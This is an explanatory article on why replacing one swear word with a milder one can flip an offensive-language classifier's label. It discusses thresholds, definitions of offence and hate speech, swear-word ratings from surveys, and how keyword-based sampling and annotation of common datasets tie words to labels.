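# Keyword sensitivity in offensive-language detection: why swapping one profanity for a milder one can change a classifier's label

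## What an offensive-language classifier decides

An offensive-language classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "offensive" or "normal", to a piece of text. Social media platforms use these classifiers to find posts that may break their rules, and researchers use them to study online abuse. Changing a single word can sometimes change the label. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ran a classifier on a tweet that ended "I just met a complete stranger that knew about her ass", and it returned "offensive". When they changed only "ass" to "butt", it returned "normal". A second classifier, which they had trained on different data, labeled both versions "normal".

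We can't tell from the first classifier's output alone whether it made a mistake. That depends partly on what "offensive" is supposed to cover. If it covers any text with a swear word, the "ass" version is offensive, the "butt" version arguably is not, and the classifier got both right. If it covers text that hurts or demeans somebody, the swap made no relevant difference, so one of the two labels must be wrong. Judging the case also requires a human judgment of each version of the tweet, which Harris and colleagues did not have because the collection they used had no labels for hate or offence.

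### From text to score to label

Most classifiers work in two steps. They first compute a score for the target class, which is the category that their developers trained them to detect. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. They then compare it with a threshold. For a text *x* with score *s(x)* and a threshold *t*:

*label(x) = target class if s(x) ≥ t, and otherwise not*

Somebody has to choose the threshold *t*, and practice varies. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists 0.6 as the usual threshold for Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier, and 0.5 for a similar public model. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation system that scores texts from 0 to 100 and offers thresholds of 20 (strict), 40 (moderate) and 60 (loose). A post that scores 50 counts as harmful under the strict and moderate settings but acceptable under the loose one. Developers who have human-labelled examples of their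 own policy can instead test many thresholds and keep the one that agrees best with those labels.

A classifier with several labels can work without a threshold. The one in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) computes a separate probability for "hate speech", "offensive" and "neither", then assigns the label with the highest probability.

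The scores come from training on examples that people have labelled. Davidson and colleagues had at least three paid workers look at each tweet and used the majority's choice as the label. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. It uses the text and the label, but not the reason for the label. If annotators called a post offensive because it humiliated someone, and the post also contained a swear word, the swear word predicts the label as well as the humiliation does and is often easier for the classifier to use.

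A classifier's score estimates how likely people like the annotators would be to apply the label. It does not measure harm, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that a text is twice as harmful as one that scores 0.45. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) recommends treating scores from two widely used commercial services, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, as the perceived likelihood of offensive or harmful language, not as ground truth.

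### How classifiers compute the score

The crudest method is to flag any text that contains a term from a word list, which requires no training. Davidson and colleagues used such a list, from the site Hatebase, to collect tweets. Its entries included "charlie" and "bird". Annotators judged only 5% of the sampled tweets to be hate speech.

A word-weight classifier learns a number for each word or short phrase from labelled examples, adds up the numbers for the words in a text, and turns the total into a score or a label. The three-label classifier above uses logistic regression, which works this way.

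BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word based on the words around it. Google trained it on large amounts of ordinary text, and other developers fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples of, say, hate speech. In the version that Yin and Zubiaga (2022) describe in *Hidden behind the obvious*, BERT's layers condense the text into one list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into a probability for each label. Both classifiers in the "ass" and "butt" experiment were fine-tuned BERT models.

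A prompted language model needs no labelled examples from its user. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with a definition of hate speech, and the model answers. Some set-ups calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, while others return only a label, so there is no score to apply a threshold to.

Including a definition in the input does not reliably fit such a model to a policy. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested this on four hate-speech datasets, with models built to choose among given answers. Adding a dataset's own definition to the prompt changed between 2.8% and 28% of a model's predictions. It significantly improved agreement with the human labels in eight of 28 comparisons and significantly worsened it in another eight.

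Older methods can still compete with prompted models. On one of those datasets, which separates hateful, offensive and normal posts, a word-weight classifier and a small relative of BERT both scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Sol, the best of the prompted models. They had an advantage because Paschalides and colleagues had trained them on that dataset's labels. On a dataset they had not been trained on, the same two classifiers scored up to 54 points lower (out of 100), because much of what they had learned was how one group of annotators distinguished the categories.

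### What the labels mean

A profanity is a swear word not aimed at a particular group, such as "damn" or "shit". A slur insults people as members of a group, such as one defined by ethnicity or sexual orientation. A keyword is any profanity or slur on a fixed list that researchers use to collect or analyse text.

The labels describe whole texts, and their usage is much less settled. The broadest is offensive language, meaning text likely to offend. Many datasets apply it to any text containing profanity, whatever the writer's intent. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) does so explicitly. One of its examples is a tweet that uses a strong profanity to express joy that the worst experience of the writer's life is over. The tweet is labelled "offensive" and, because it attacks nobody, "untargeted".

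Abusive language is text meant to hurt or demean someone, with or without keywords. Yin and Zubiaga write that offensiveness depends on the wording and how the receiver feels about it, while abuse depends on intention. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) puts more weight on effect, defining abusive language as hurtful language that harms, insults, demeans or intimidates individuals or groups.

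*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers, defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, such as one defined by race, religion or sexual orientation, or that targets people for belonging to such a group. Under this definition, a vicious message to a neighbour about his parking is abusive but not hate speech. Which groups count also varies. One of the datasets in the 2026 comparison leaves out attacks on people merely for being male, white or heterosexual.

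Profanity and hate can each occur without the other. "Damn, the train is late again" is benign profanity because it contains a profanity but attacks nobody. "Immigrants are a lower sort of human and should not live near us" contains no profanity or slur, but it is hate speech under any of the definitions above. Researchers call text like the second sentence implicit abuse, where "implicit" means only that no keyword is present. The term can mislead because such text can be as blunt as this example.

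The label for the complaint about the train depends on the dataset. It is offensive under the scheme of Zampieri and colleagues. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) gave annotators a definition of "abusive" that included rude language "using profanity" to "show intense emotion", so the complaint could count as abusive there. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, counts swearing as "abuse" and allows no bad language in its neutral class. Röttger and colleagues label text only as hateful or non-hateful, and under their scheme the complaint is non-hateful. Each label is correct by its own definition, and a classifier will reproduce whichever one its training data contains.

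Annotators also have trouble telling the categories apart. Founta and colleagues at first offered "offensive" and "abusive" as separate labels. Between 10 and 20 people labeled each of 88 tweets, and the two labels overlapped so heavily that the researchers combined them with "aggressive" into a single label, "abusive". In a follow-up round after the merger, at least four in five annotators agreed on almost 70% of the tweets.

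Distinguishing offensive language from hate speech is no easier for current models. Paschalides and colleagues report that GPT-6 Sol labeled 42% of the merely offensive posts in a three-label test as hate speech.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a text that the classifier assigns to the target class but a careful human would not. A false negative is a text that belongs in the target class but that the classifier leaves out. Davidson and colleagues found both in their own classifier's results. In one tweet, the writer called someone "a damn good actor" and, speaking as a gay man, welcomed an openly gay lead in a major film. The classifier did not classify the tweet as harmless, probably because it contained words for sexual orientation. Another tweet said that anyone who was not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States. It contained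 no slurs or swear words, and the classifier labelled it "neither".

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more of the target class (higher recall), but usually a smaller share of the flagged texts belongs to that class (lower precision). Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured this tradeoff on 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Three trained annotators had labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages they studied.

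The false positives were mainly profane or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group. On average, such tweets made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores. This is perhaps the best evidence that confusing swearing with hate matters outside the laboratory, because the sample represents a full day of ordinary posting and was not gathered by searching for swear words.

A false positive can silence legitimate speech, including replies that argue against hate, while a false negative leaves the people under attack exposed to abuse.

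The idea of "a careful human" is somewhat idealised, because human annotators disagree. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Tonneau and colleagues report only moderate agreement, 0.50, for their tweets. Röttger and colleagues reached 0.93, but they had written their sentences to be clear-cut and dropped the few on which annotators split. Many real posts may have no single right label.

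### What a flip can prove

A swap test replaces only one word in a text and compares the classifier's labels before and after. If the predicted label changes, that is a flip. An edit is label-preserving if a careful human would still give the text the same label afterwards.

| | The classifier's label stays | The classifier's label flips |
|---|---|---|
| **The human label stays** | Both predictions right, or both wrong | Exactly one prediction wrong |
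| **The human label changes** | Exactly one prediction wrong | Both predictions right, or both wrong |

When an edit flips a classifier's prediction, the flip proves an error only if the correct label stays the same. Even then, a human label is needed to tell which of the two predictions was wrong. Changing "damn" to "darn" in a complaint about a train doesn't change whether the complaint is hateful, so if a hate-speech classifier flips from "hateful" to "non-hateful", its prediction on the original was a false positive. If the classifier is meant to detect any profanity, a flip from "profane" to "not profane" may be correct.

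Other one-word edits should change a classifier's label. Röttger and colleagues pair "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants", and a classifier that gives both the same label is wrong about one of them. But giving them the correct labels doesn't prove that a classifier understands the sentences. A word list containing "hate" would also label this pair correctly, but it would wrongly flag "I hate cauliflower" as well.

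Replacing a strong swear word with a milder one falls between these cases. The milder word may make the text less offensive, or it may leave the text as insulting or as harmless as before. A changed label may therefore reflect a real change in the text or only the classifier's dependence on a particular word.

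## Why strong and mild swear words are not interchangeable

"Ass" and "butt" literally refer to the same part of the body, but many people who would say "butt" in front of a child or a job interviewer would avoid "ass". Because the words differ in more than what they refer to, swapping them in the tweet about the complete stranger can give a classifier a reason to change its label.

### Reference, attitude and offence

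A word's reference is what it names in the world, such as an animal, a body part or a group of people. Its expressive meaning is the attitude a speaker shows by choosing it, such as irritation or delight. Offence is the audience's reaction, so someone can swear out of joy and still offend a person who overhears.

In *The expressive dimension*, the linguist Christopher Potts analyzes words like "damn" and "bastard" by separating a sentence's descriptive content, which can be true or false, from its expressive content, which changes the emotional setting of a conversation as soon as somebody says the word. "The damn dog is on the couch" is true whenever "The dog is on the couch" is true, and "damn" adds only the speaker's annoyance. If the speaker says the damn dog is not on the couch, "not" applies only to the dog's location, and the sentence still expresses annoyance.

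Replacing "damn" with "darn" does not change what a sentence describes. It may make the speaker's attitude seem a little weaker, and fewer people are likely to mind.

The word alone doesn't determine the attitude expressed, though. In *Expressives and the limits of compositionality* (2013), Potts lists "the damn dog" next to "damn good", where the same word strengthens praise. The attitude also isn't always the writer's. In "My father won't lend that bastard Webster a penny", "bastard" may reflect the father's opinion of Webster rather than the writer's.

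Potts makes no claims about slurs in those slides. Slurs differ from "damn" in a way that matters for swap tests, because a slur usually refers to a group as well as expressing contempt for it. Deleting a slur can therefore remove the only mention of the people under attack, whereas deleting "damn" removes almost no information.

Potts's theory describes what swear words do in a sentence, but not why a speaker picks "damn" over "darn". In *Filling the emotion gap in linguistic theory*, a reply to Potts, the psychologists Timothy Jay and Kristin Janschewitz argued that a fuller theory would need research on how people choose particular words. They report some of that research in *The pragmatics of swearing* (2008). In their view, a swear word's main meaning is connotative, which means it lies in emotional associations rather than reference. They count "This pie is pretty fucking good!" as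 polite because it promotes harmony between speaker and listener, but the same word as rude when a speaker uses it to attack somebody.

Jay and Janschewitz also asked college students to rate how offensive and how likely imagined scenes with swearing would be. The ratings depended on the particular word, but also on who was speaking to whom and where. Most of the public swearing in their field studies was part of ordinary conversation, and in thousands of recorded incidents they never saw it lead to physical aggression.

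Even words listed as synonyms can refer to the same thing in one sentence and to different things in another. Sigurbergsson and Derczynski (2019), in *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish*, quote an English tweet that ends "my ass still on vacation mode". Here "my ass" means roughly "I", not a body part. If "butt" replaced "ass", a reader might take the phrase literally or find it odd. Anyone running a swap test therefore has to check each sentence as well as the pair of words.

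### How people rate the words

Some of the most detailed measurements of how people react to individual swear words come from broadcasting. Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to study these reactions and published the results in *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (October 2026). Ipsos surveyed 4,289 adults in March 2026 about 183 words and phrases. At least 1,000 people rated how acceptable each term would be on television before and after the 9 p.m. watershed. Broadcasters should not generally show material that is unsuitable for children before that time. Ipsos also held 24 focus groups and ten in-depth interviews.

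The participants consistently distinguished swearing from discriminatory language. They found swearing more acceptable because they did not see it as aimed at particular groups, and they were more tolerant of it after 9 p.m. They considered some terms for race, nationality and ethnicity harmful at any hour. They also minded religious exclamations less than language aimed at religious groups.

The watershed shows how much a word's offensiveness can vary while everything else about it stays the same. "Shit" refers to the same thing and can express the same annoyance at 8:55 p.m. and 9:05 p.m., but the audience is probably different.

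Ofcom's earlier guide, *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021), has the clearest ratings for words that are similar in meaning but differ in strength. It rates words as mild, moderate or strong. Mild words are unlikely to concern audiences in most circumstances. Moderate words have more potential to offend, so broadcasters should think harder about the context. Strong words are highly offensive, and broadcasters need a clear justification for using them.

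| Shared meaning | Milder word | Stronger word |
|---|---|---|
| Excrement | "crap" (mild) | "shit" (moderate) |
| Testicles, or nonsense | "balls" (mild) | "bollocks" (moderate) |
| A disliked person | "git" (mild) | "bastard" (moderate) |
| The f-word and its substitutes | "feck", "effing" (mild) | the f-word itself (strong) |

The last pair is the most informative because "effing" is the first letter of the f-word with an ending attached, and every adult who knows it knows which word it replaces. Meaning can hardly explain why the two words are two categories apart. People seem to react to the form of the word, and a speaker who says "effing" shows some wish to avoid offending them. Jay and Janschewitz similarly define euphemisms as terms that people use to avoid more offensive ones.

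A milder related word is not always a good comparison. Ofcom rated "arse" mild and "arsehole" moderate, but people mostly use "arsehole" as an insult, so the two words differ in use as well as in strength. The guide's list of words for body parts includes neither "ass" nor "butt", so for the pair in the stranger tweet, these ratings support only an informed guess that "butt" is milder than "ass".

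The 2021 categories and the 2026 ratings cannot be compared word by word. In 2021 the same 368 people rated all 186 words, according to Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio*. Ofcom then combined those ratings with the views of discussion groups and gave each word a single category. The 2026 guide gives each term two ratings, one for before the 9 p.m. watershed and one for after. A word could therefore look milder after 9 p.m. in 2026 than it did in 2021 even if nobody had changed their mind. Only the broad patterns are comparable, and Ofcom describes those as largely unchanged, including the line that people draw between swearing and discriminatory language. The 2021 pairs have the advantage that the same respondents rated both words.

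Single ratings also hide disagreement. In 2021, different discussion groups placed the f-word in each of the three categories. Older people tended to call it strong, the middle age group consistently called it moderate, and younger people were divided. Many survey respondents found it hard to rate any word without knowing how it was used. All of these people were judging whether a word belonged on television, where children might hear it, rather than whether a particular post offends its readers. The order of the words therefore probably applies to social media better than the categories do.

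### What the rest of the text adds

Ratings of isolated words don't account for the sentence around them. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) instead scores 6,000 whole English comments from Reddit on a scale from −1 (most supportive) to 1 (most offensive).

Annotators saw four comments at a time and picked the most offensive and the least offensive, a method known as best-worst scaling, instead of rating each comment with a number. Each answer determines the order of five of the six possible pairs. If A is the most offensive and D the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C both rank above D, but the order of B and C is still unknown.

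Each comment appeared in eight different sets of four, and six people judged each set, which gave 48 judgments per comment. The score is a simple count:

*score = (times chosen as most offensive − times chosen as least offensive) ÷ number of judgments*

A comment that annotators chose as the most offensive 30 times and the least offensive 6 times would score (30 − 6) ÷ 48 = 0.5.

Unlike ordinary labeling, the method doesn't require annotators to agree on where "offensive" begins. It also helps when an annotator's standards shift. Someone who has just read several vile comments may stop seeing a moderately rude one as offensive, but can still tell which of two comments is worse. Hada and colleagues tested the scores by repeatedly splitting the judgments at random into two halves and scoring the comments from each half separately. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where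 1 would be perfect agreement.

Of the 6,000 comments, 868 contained at least one word from a list of swear words. Their scores leaned towards the offensive end but varied widely. Some low-scoring comments used swearing for enthusiasm or emphasis, in phrases such as "Hell yes", "sure as hell love it" and "uncomfortable as shit". A comment that called torture awesome and proposed murdering the families of terrorists contained no swear words and scored 0.5.

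"Ass" was among the words most closely associated with the two most offensive of five equal bands on the scale. It is tempting to conclude that "ass" made those comments offensive. But "muslim" and "gay" were also among the top words in one of those bands, and neither is an offensive word. A word can be common in offensive comments because of what people say around it. (For "ass", both explanations may be partly true.)

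Hada and colleagues also trained three models to predict the scores, then repeated the experiment without the 868 comments that contained swear words. The correlation between predicted and human scores fell from 0.87 to 0.78 for BERT, and from 0.83 to 0.70 for an older type of neural network. The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly, because the remaining comments cover a different range of scores. Still, swear words evidently helped the models, which could also predict the scores fairly well without them.

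Ruddit can show that a swear word does not determine how offensive a text is. But because it compares different comments rather than two versions of the same comment, it can't show how much the offensiveness rating of "uncomfortable as shit" would change with "crap" in place of "shit". Measuring that would require people to rate both versions.

### When a flip is justified

A label flip is justified if a careful human, using the definition of the target class, would change the label in the same direction, but not if they would keep it.

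Sigurbergsson and Derczynski used one of the broadest definitions of offensive language. They collected 3,600 Danish comments from Reddit and a newspaper's Facebook page. Two annotators first labelled the same 100 posts, and their judgments of which were offensive overlapped by only 42% (Jaccard index). One main cause of the disagreement was harmless swearing. A typical post, which Sigurbergsson and Derczynski call "rather mild", said it wasn't some man's fault that a woman couldn't work out how to boil pasta, with the English f-word in front of "pasta".

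The annotators resolved the disagreement with a rule that any post containing profanity is offensive. They also agreed not to guess at context beyond the post itself. Under these rules, the pasta remark became offensive. A post saying that certain unnamed people should be "sent home" rather than helped home became non-offensive because it contained no profanity and named no group, although it might well have been about immigrants. The rules made labelling much easier and more consistent, and one person then labelled the remaining comments. In the finished collection, 189 of the 441 offensive comments had no clear target.

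A classifier trained on those labels should stop labeling the pasta remark offensive when somebody removes the f-word, since the profanity was the only reason for the label. The change in label would not show whether the remark hurt anyone.

Under a rule like this, though, replacing a strong profanity with a milder one should not change the label, because "crap" breaks the rule just as "shit" does. The label should change only if the new word doesn't count as a profanity, so somebody has to decide which words count. The pasta post also contains "sgu", a mild Danish oath, but Sigurbergsson and Derczynski attribute the label to the f-word alone. If "butt" replaced "ass", the label would depend on whether the annotators treated "butt" as a profanity.

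When offensiveness is graded, a milder word can make a comment less offensive without changing its label. Suppose a platform labels any comment above 0.2 on the Ruddit scale as offensive, and a milder word lowers a comment's score by 0.1. A comment at 0.25 would drop to 0.15 and should lose the label, while a comment at 0.6 would drop to 0.5 and should keep it.

The strength of a general profanity usually doesn't affect whether a message is hate speech. A call to expel a religious minority is hateful whether it ends in "damn it" or "darn it".

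| Target class | A milder profanity replaces a strong one | A neutral word replaces a slur |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness above a chosen level | The label may rightly change | The label may rightly change |
| Any profanity or insult | The label should change only if no profanity or insult remains | The label should change only if no profanity or insult remains |
| Hate speech | The label usually should stay | The label should change if the slur was the only attack on the group |

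The word "usually" in the table allows for cases where a general profanity carries the hostility. "The immigrants next door are having a party" is a neutral report. "The damn immigrants next door are having a party" expresses annoyance, which a reader could reasonably take to be about immigrants rather than the noise. Deleting "damn" removes the only sign of hostility, but replacing it with "darn" leaves some in place, so a careful human might hesitate over both the "damn" and "darn" versions.

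Slurs need more care because a single word can both name a group and express contempt for it. If "idiot" replaces the slur in "Get lost, you [slur]", the message is still abusive but no longer attacks anyone for belonging to a group, so a hate-speech classifier should change its label. In "[Slur]s should not be allowed to vote", replacing the slur with the group's ordinary name makes the sentence less crude, but it still calls for denying the group the vote, so the hate-speech label should stay. When members of a group use a reclaimed slur to greet friends, the text is not hateful, so the classifier should label it non-hateful both before and after the swap.

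These examples also show that the choice of replacement matters. Replacing a slur with "idiot" removes the reference to the group, while replacing it with the group's ordinary name keeps the reference and removes the contempt. A researcher who calls both edits "removing the slur" and expects the same result from each would misinterpret at least one of the results.

### Differences between communities and periods

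Whatever the target class, people have to judge what counts as offensive, and their judgments vary with age, place and upbringing. Jay and Janschewitz report that children are more sensitive than adults to words such as "fart" and "dork". Swear words carry more emotional force in a person's first language than in languages learned later. In some Indigenous communities in Australia, swearing in front of one's mother is not rude. Yet Australian police have routinely arrested Indigenous teenagers for using words that the officers use freely in public, so the consequences of a word can depend heavily on who says it.

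How offensive a word seems can vary by region, even within one country. "Bawbag" is a Scottish word for the scrotum that is also used as an insult, and fewer than 40% of respondents in Ofcom's 2021 survey knew it. Scottish participants in the discussions rated it mild or not offensive. An annotator from elsewhere who looked it up in a dictionary might judge it differently.

Tolerance can also move in different directions at about the same time. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom's participants in 2026 felt that society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discriminatory language. In New Zealand, a late 2025 survey published in the Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA) report *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* (2026) found that tolerance for strong language had fallen since 2021, partly reversing a long rise in tolerance. The two results are not quite comparable, because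 the British participants described their society, while the New Zealand study compared survey answers over time. In both countries, terms aimed at racial or ethnic groups ranked among the least acceptable.

Over longer periods, a word can acquire a new insulting sense. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled a list of 19 English words that have both neutral and derogatory senses, including "snowflake", "ratchet", "curry" and "swine". They started from more than 21,000 entries in existing word lists. They considered only words that appeared both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024, many of them from extremist forums.

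Franzese and colleagues narrowed the list with language models. One model read each word's dictionary definitions without seeing the word, so that its modern reputation could not influence the answer. Two larger models then judged the surviving words, once as an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a present-day one. A word became a candidate if it was offensive to one linguist and harmless to the other. Finally, the researchers read up to ten examples of each candidate from each period.

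Most of the 19 words kept their old meaning. "Snowflake" still refers to frozen water, but it is now also an insult for a person the speaker considers fragile. A swap test has no single correct result for such a word, because replacing "snowflake" with "ice crystal" preserves the meaning of a weather report but makes an insult nonsensical.

The list gives good examples but is not exhaustive. When the same model repeated the task, its word choices overlapped by only about 20% on average, so different runs might have produced a different list. Franzese and colleagues combined ten runs from each model and kept only the words that both models had found. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory, which the researchers attribute to their sources. Newspaper editors before 1964 rarely printed abusive language, so a once-common insult that has since softened would seldom have appeared in their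 papers.

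## How training data ties words to labels

Harris and colleagues tried two classifiers on "ass" and "butt", and the classifiers, which had learned from different collections of labelled tweets, disagreed. Such collections strongly affect which words push a text towards "offensive". How researchers found the texts and what they told the people who labelled them both matter.

### Why researchers search for swear words

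Offensive posts are rare and hateful ones are rarer. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful ranged from 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

At that rate, a researcher has to label about 143,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. Three people labelled each tweet in *HateDay*, so finding roughly 1,700 hateful tweets took 720,000 judgments. Nearly all of that work produces examples of ordinary posts, which are already plentiful.

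Most researchers look for posts that are more likely than average to be offensive, and the easiest way is to search for slurs and profanities. This saves a great deal of money, but the search terms then appear throughout the dataset, and annotators never see hateful posts that lack them.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) measures how well datasets cover hate speech that contains no known hate word, by counting such posts for every 100 hateful posts that do contain one. A dataset collected only with hate words necessarily scores 0. The dataset of Founta and colleagues, which combines a word-based search with random sampling, scores 10.4. In the dataset built for the 2021 study without filtering by hate words, 14% of tweets were hateful, a larger share than in Founta and colleagues' data. Researchers can therefore find enough examples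 without a word list, although using one is the most convenient method.

### How researchers built three common datasets

Davidson and colleagues relied the most on keywords to choose tweets. They searched Twitter for terms from the Hatebase list, found 33,458 users who had used them, and downloaded those users' timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets. From these they took a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a Hatebase term and gave them to annotators to label.

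The researchers tried to counteract this in their instructions. They gave annotators a definition of hate speech with a paragraph of explanation, asked them to think about context, and told them that a word, however offensive, did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. By majority vote, the annotators labelled 76% of the tweets offensive, 5% hate speech and about 17% neither. They unanimously labelled only 1.3% of the tweets hate speech.

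Some annotators apparently judged tweets by the offensive words in them. One tweet that applied a sexist insult to curiosity was labelled as hate speech, perhaps because the annotators thought "curiosity" was a person. Another with the same label used a slur only to protest against a sports team's racist name. Davidson and colleagues suspect that annotators skimmed such tweets. They also noticed that annotators tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive, so the label often depended on the type of insult.

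To get a more natural sample, Founta and colleagues collected 32 million tweets over 11 days in 2017, removed spam, retweets and tweets in other languages, and drew 87.5% of their final 80,000 at random from the rest. The other 12.5% came from a "boosted" sample, in which every tweet had to contain at least one word from Hatebase or from a list of profanities called No Swearing, and score as strongly negative on an automatic sentiment test. In a comparison of 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 boosted ones, the boosted set had almost as many abusive tweets as the random set had normal ones. Abusive and hateful tweets made up only about 4% of the random set.

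Five crowdworkers labeled each tweet as abusive, hateful, normal or spam after reading short definitions. Nearly half of the workers came from Venezuela and about 10% from the United States. Many were probably judging tweets in a second language, which may have encouraged them to rely on swear words they recognized, though this is a guess.

For the third dataset, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), Zampieri and colleagues searched less directly, for phrases that often appear in offensive tweets without being offensive themselves, such as "you are" and "gun control", and for replies to the right-wing news site Breitbart. They dropped terms that returned too few offensive tweets in a trial, such as "they are" (5.9%). Half of the final 14,100 tweets came from political searches. The most productive search retrieved tweets that Twitter had flagged as unsafe, 58.9% of which were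 offensive.

This approach avoids collecting tweets by their swear words, but other words can still become associated with the label. Annotators labelled 38% of the tweets found with "liberals" as offensive, compared with 23% for "conservatives" and 21% for "you are". A classifier trained on these tweets could learn to treat "liberals" as weak evidence of offence. Swear words also become associated with the label because OLID's broad definition of offence covers tweets such as "damn she is hot af".

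OLID became influential through a public competition. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results.

In *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) relabelled OLID's offensive tweets to find out which were abusive, and called the result AbuseEval. The researchers did the labelling themselves instead of using crowdworkers. They followed a decision tree with questions such as whether the message expresses a complete thought, whether the abusive words appear only inside a quotation, and whether a profanity demeans a person or group. They labelled a tweet not abusive if they couldn't interpret it without knowing the conversation around it.

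Of the 4,400 offensive tweets in OLID's training set, 1,651 were labelled not abusive under these rules. Even the researchers who wrote the rules found the distinction hard to make. Three of them reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 on a trial of 100 tweets, and 0.86 when they labelled the same tweets again after discussing their disagreements. The second figure probably overstates how well the guidelines would work on tweets the annotators hadn't discussed.

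### Counting the keywords

Yin and Zubiaga made the most detailed comparison of the three datasets. They checked every text against 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 profanities from No Swearing, then compared the matches with the labels. To make the datasets comparable, they converted all labels to "abuse", "offensive" and "normal". Hate speech in the Davidson and Founta datasets became "abuse". Founta's "abusive" became "offensive", because the definition of that label does not include intent, and Founta's "spam" became "normal".

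Yin and Zubiaga distinguish two properties of a dataset. Keyword intensity is the share of texts that contain a keyword. Keyword dependency is how strongly a keyword's presence is associated with the label. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Davidson | Founta | AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 24,783 | 99,996 | 14,100 |
| Texts with a keyword (intensity) | 99% | 32% | 15% |
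| Offensive or abusive, among texts with a keyword | 84% | 83% | 72% |
| Offensive or abusive, among texts without one | 22% | 8% | 26% |
| Keyword present, among offensive or abusive texts | 99.8% | 82% | 32% |
| Keyword present, among normal texts | 96% | 8% | 6% |

In Founta, annotators labelled 26,428 of the 31,945 texts with a keyword as offensive or abusive, but only 5,687 of the 68,051 texts without one. Keywords there are about 10 times as common in offensive or abusive texts as in normal ones, compared with about 5 times in AbuseEval and only 1.04 times in Davidson (the ratio of the last two rows of the table).

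The dataset with the most keywords has the weakest association between keywords and labels because a feature that nearly every text has cannot separate one group of texts from another. A simple rule illustrates this by flagging every text that contains a keyword and calling the rest normal. In Founta, the rule matches 89% of the labels, compared with 68% for calling every text normal, so a classifier gains a lot by learning it. In Davidson, it matches 83.7% of the labels, barely more than the 83.2% matched by flagging every text.

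To do better on the Davidson data, a classifier has to learn which keywords matter or use the rest of the tweet. The choice of keyword does help predict the label. Davidson and colleagues found that some slurs appeared in both hateful and offensive tweets, while others generally indicated hate speech, and that Hatebase terms such as "bird" mostly appeared in harmless tweets. Yin and Zubiaga found slurs about sexual orientation fairly often in the dataset's hate speech class but very rarely in its other two classes.

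Low keyword dependency does not guarantee stable labels in swap tests, because the measure treats all 1,830 words alike, so "damn" counts the same as the worst racial slur. A classifier trained on the Davidson data might ignore whether a text has a keyword and still change its label when one keyword replaces another.

Yin and Zubiaga themselves measured dependency with a chi-squared statistic, which compares the observed counts with those expected if keywords and labels were unrelated:

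*χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected*

If keywords and labels were unrelated in Founta, about 21,700 of its normal texts would contain a keyword, but only 5,517 do. The chi-squared statistic for the link between keywords and labels is 57,343 for Founta, 1,831 for AbuseEval and 619 for Davidson. These values exaggerate Founta's lead because the statistic grows with the size of the dataset. Cramér's V adjusts for size by dividing the statistic by the number of texts and taking the square root, which gives a value between 0 and 1. It ranks the datasets in the same order, with 0.76 for Founta, 0.36 for AbuseEval and 0.16 for Davidson.

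All these figures depend on the word lists. When Caselli and colleagues read OLID's offensive tweets, they found a profanity or slur in 3,055 of 4,640. The lists that Yin and Zubiaga used matched only 1,471 of the same tweets. People recognize abbreviations such as "af" and can look up unfamiliar slang, as Caselli and colleagues did, so AbuseEval probably contains far more swearing than the table shows. The lists also produce false matches, since some of Davidson's normal tweets "with a keyword" are about birds.

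### Sampling or annotation?

Yin and Zubiaga trace intensity mainly to sampling and dependency mainly to annotation. The link between sampling and intensity is hard to dispute. Davidson and colleagues used Hatebase to collect their tweets, so almost all of them will contain keywords if Hatebase is also used to count keywords.

The second link is less certain. Yin and Zubiaga attribute Davidson's low dependency to its instruction not to judge by isolated words, and Founta's high dependency to brief definitions and the use of crowdworkers. Those probably contributed, but with keywords in 99% of the texts, the association in Davidson would have been weak whatever the annotators did. The share of texts labelled offensive or abusive also drops from 84% to 22% among the 220 without a keyword, which suggests that words still mattered.

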